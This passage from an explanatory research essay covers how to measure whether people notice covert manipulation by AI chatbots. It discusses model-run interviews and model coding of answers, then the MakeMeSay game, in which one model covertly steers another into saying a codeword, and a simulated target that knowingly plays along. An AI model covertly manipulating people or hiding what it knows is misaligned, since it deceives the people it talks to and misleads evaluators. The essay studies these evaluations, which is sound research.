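Yun's and Smith's teams both used human interviewers, which is expensive if hundreds of people need follow-up questions. A language model could ask these questions instead. Unlike a fixed questionnaire, it could respond to "it was a bit pushy" with "What was it pushy about?" It also wouldn't look disappointed by the answer. In the experiment with 624 students, answering on a computer raised awareness scores a little.

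An improvised follow-up can easily become a leading question. If a participant says the assistant was pushy and the model interviewing her replies "So you felt it was trying to sell you something?", it has suggested the suspicion that the researchers wanted to measure. She has also just talked to a chatbot that may have misled her, so she could reasonably wonder whether the interviewer is part of the trick.

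The researchers can limit these risks by fixing the main questions and letting the model choose only from a list of neutral follow-ups, such as "Can you give an example?" and "When did you first think that?" They should also keep the hidden aim and the participant's group out of the model's instructions until the disclosure, so the model can't reveal them early. To test whether the follow-ups create suspicion, they could give a random half of each group a fixed questionnaire instead. If the model's interview increases reports of noticing an influence, compared with the questionnaire, as much after control conversations as after steered ones, it is probably encouraging people to say yes.

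Models could also code the written answers, but their coding may be unreliable. Smith and colleagues had a model try to identify manipulative tactics from the chatbot's replies alone. Two of the researchers independently labelled 100 replies and agreed only modestly with each other, with kappas from .35 to .49. The model's agreement with them was close to chance, with kappas from .01 to .11.

Those figures concern tactics in a chatbot's messages. Participants' accounts of what they noticed may be easier to code, because "Does this person say that the assistant was pushing the warranty?" is a much narrower question than "Is this flattery?" Smith's team also found that people can code conversations reliably with enough preparation. After refining their definitions on 30 conversations, three of the researchers labelled the users' responses in another 20 with an agreement of .82 on Krippendorff's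 alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

A model should pass the same kind of test before it replaces human coders. Two people could code a few hundred answers from all the groups, and the researchers could check whether the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. The researchers should check each group separately, because a model might recognise confident statements from informed participants but miss the vaguer remarks of people who became suspicious on their own. If the model's errors are similar across the groups, the correction formula largely corrects for them, because an answer the model overlooks lowers the hit rate in the same way as a participant who keeps quiet.

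### Simulated targets

In some tests, one language model tries to manipulate another, with no human participants. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a game called MakeMeSay, in which the manipulator gets a codeword such as "crate" and tries to make the target say it without arousing suspicion. The target plays a human and hasn't been told about the game. After the conversation, it gets an explanation and has to guess the codeword. The manipulator breaks the rules if it says the word before the target does. It wins if the target said the word first and can't identify it, and loses if the target never said the word or guesses it correctly.

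This final question resembles the end of a funnel debriefing, since the target answers only after learning that there was a codeword. A correct guess therefore doesn't show that the target suspected anything during the conversation. The target may have reread the text afterward and noticed that the other player kept bringing up wooden boxes. Conversely, a target might find the conversation strangely one-sided at the time, but guess "box" instead of "crate" and count as unaware.

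The manipulator's overall win rate doesn't show how often targets notice the manipulation, because the manipulator can also fail by never getting the target to say the word. *MakeMeSay*, the documentation for a version in the Inspect Evals collection, reports these outcomes separately. In a trial of 20 games, the manipulator won 35%, lost 30% and broke the rules in 20%, and the target was aware of the manipulation in the other 15%. That is only three games, so the true rate of awareness could plausibly be from about 3% to 38%.

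In some versions, another model judges whether the target noticed. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran MakeMeSay and eight other persuasion tests on the same 15 models. When a second model rejudged the MakeMeSay games, its verdicts agreed with the first judge's at a kappa of only .63, although the two judges ranked the manipulators almost identically. So the judges may be good enough for comparing manipulators but not for deciding whether a particular target noticed. The researchers compared their judge with human verdicts on only one task, which concerned the quality of arguments rather than noticing.

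One of the 15 models, Claude Fable 5.1, scored zero on MakeMeSay because it refused every game. Its targets had no attempt to notice, but someone who saw only the score might think they had caught it every time.

A simulated target can also go along with the manipulation knowingly. In an example from *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), the target's reasoning showed that it knew there was a hidden codeword. From hints about summer food and a "midnight hue", it gave "blueberry" a probability of about 56%. It then decided to mention blueberries to improve the other player's chance of success, much as the woman in Page's experiment marked Bill as bad to help the experiment. Without the reasoning, the transcript would look like successful covert influence.

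Even a target that knows nothing about the game differs from a person in ways that affect whether it notices an influence. It can usually draw on the whole conversation when it answers, whereas people forget much of what they read. It has no payment to lose and nobody to be embarrassed in front of, so it lacks many of people's reasons for keeping quiet. Its suspicion also depends on which model is used. Dementaviciute and colleagues used the same small model as the target in all their games and warn that such a target may respond differently from people. A more capable model might guess far more codewords from the same conversations.

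To test whether simulated suspicion predicts human suspicion, researchers could interview people about real conversations using a protocol like the one above. They could then give a model each transcript, one message at a time, and ask it the same questions. The model should report suspicion more often in the conversations where people did, and report none in the control conversations. A similar overall rate isn't enough, because a model could match a human rate of 20% while flagging entirely different conversations. Until a model passes such a test, its reports are useful mainly in pilot work, such as finding chatbots whose aim is far too obvious before researchers pay participants to talk to them.
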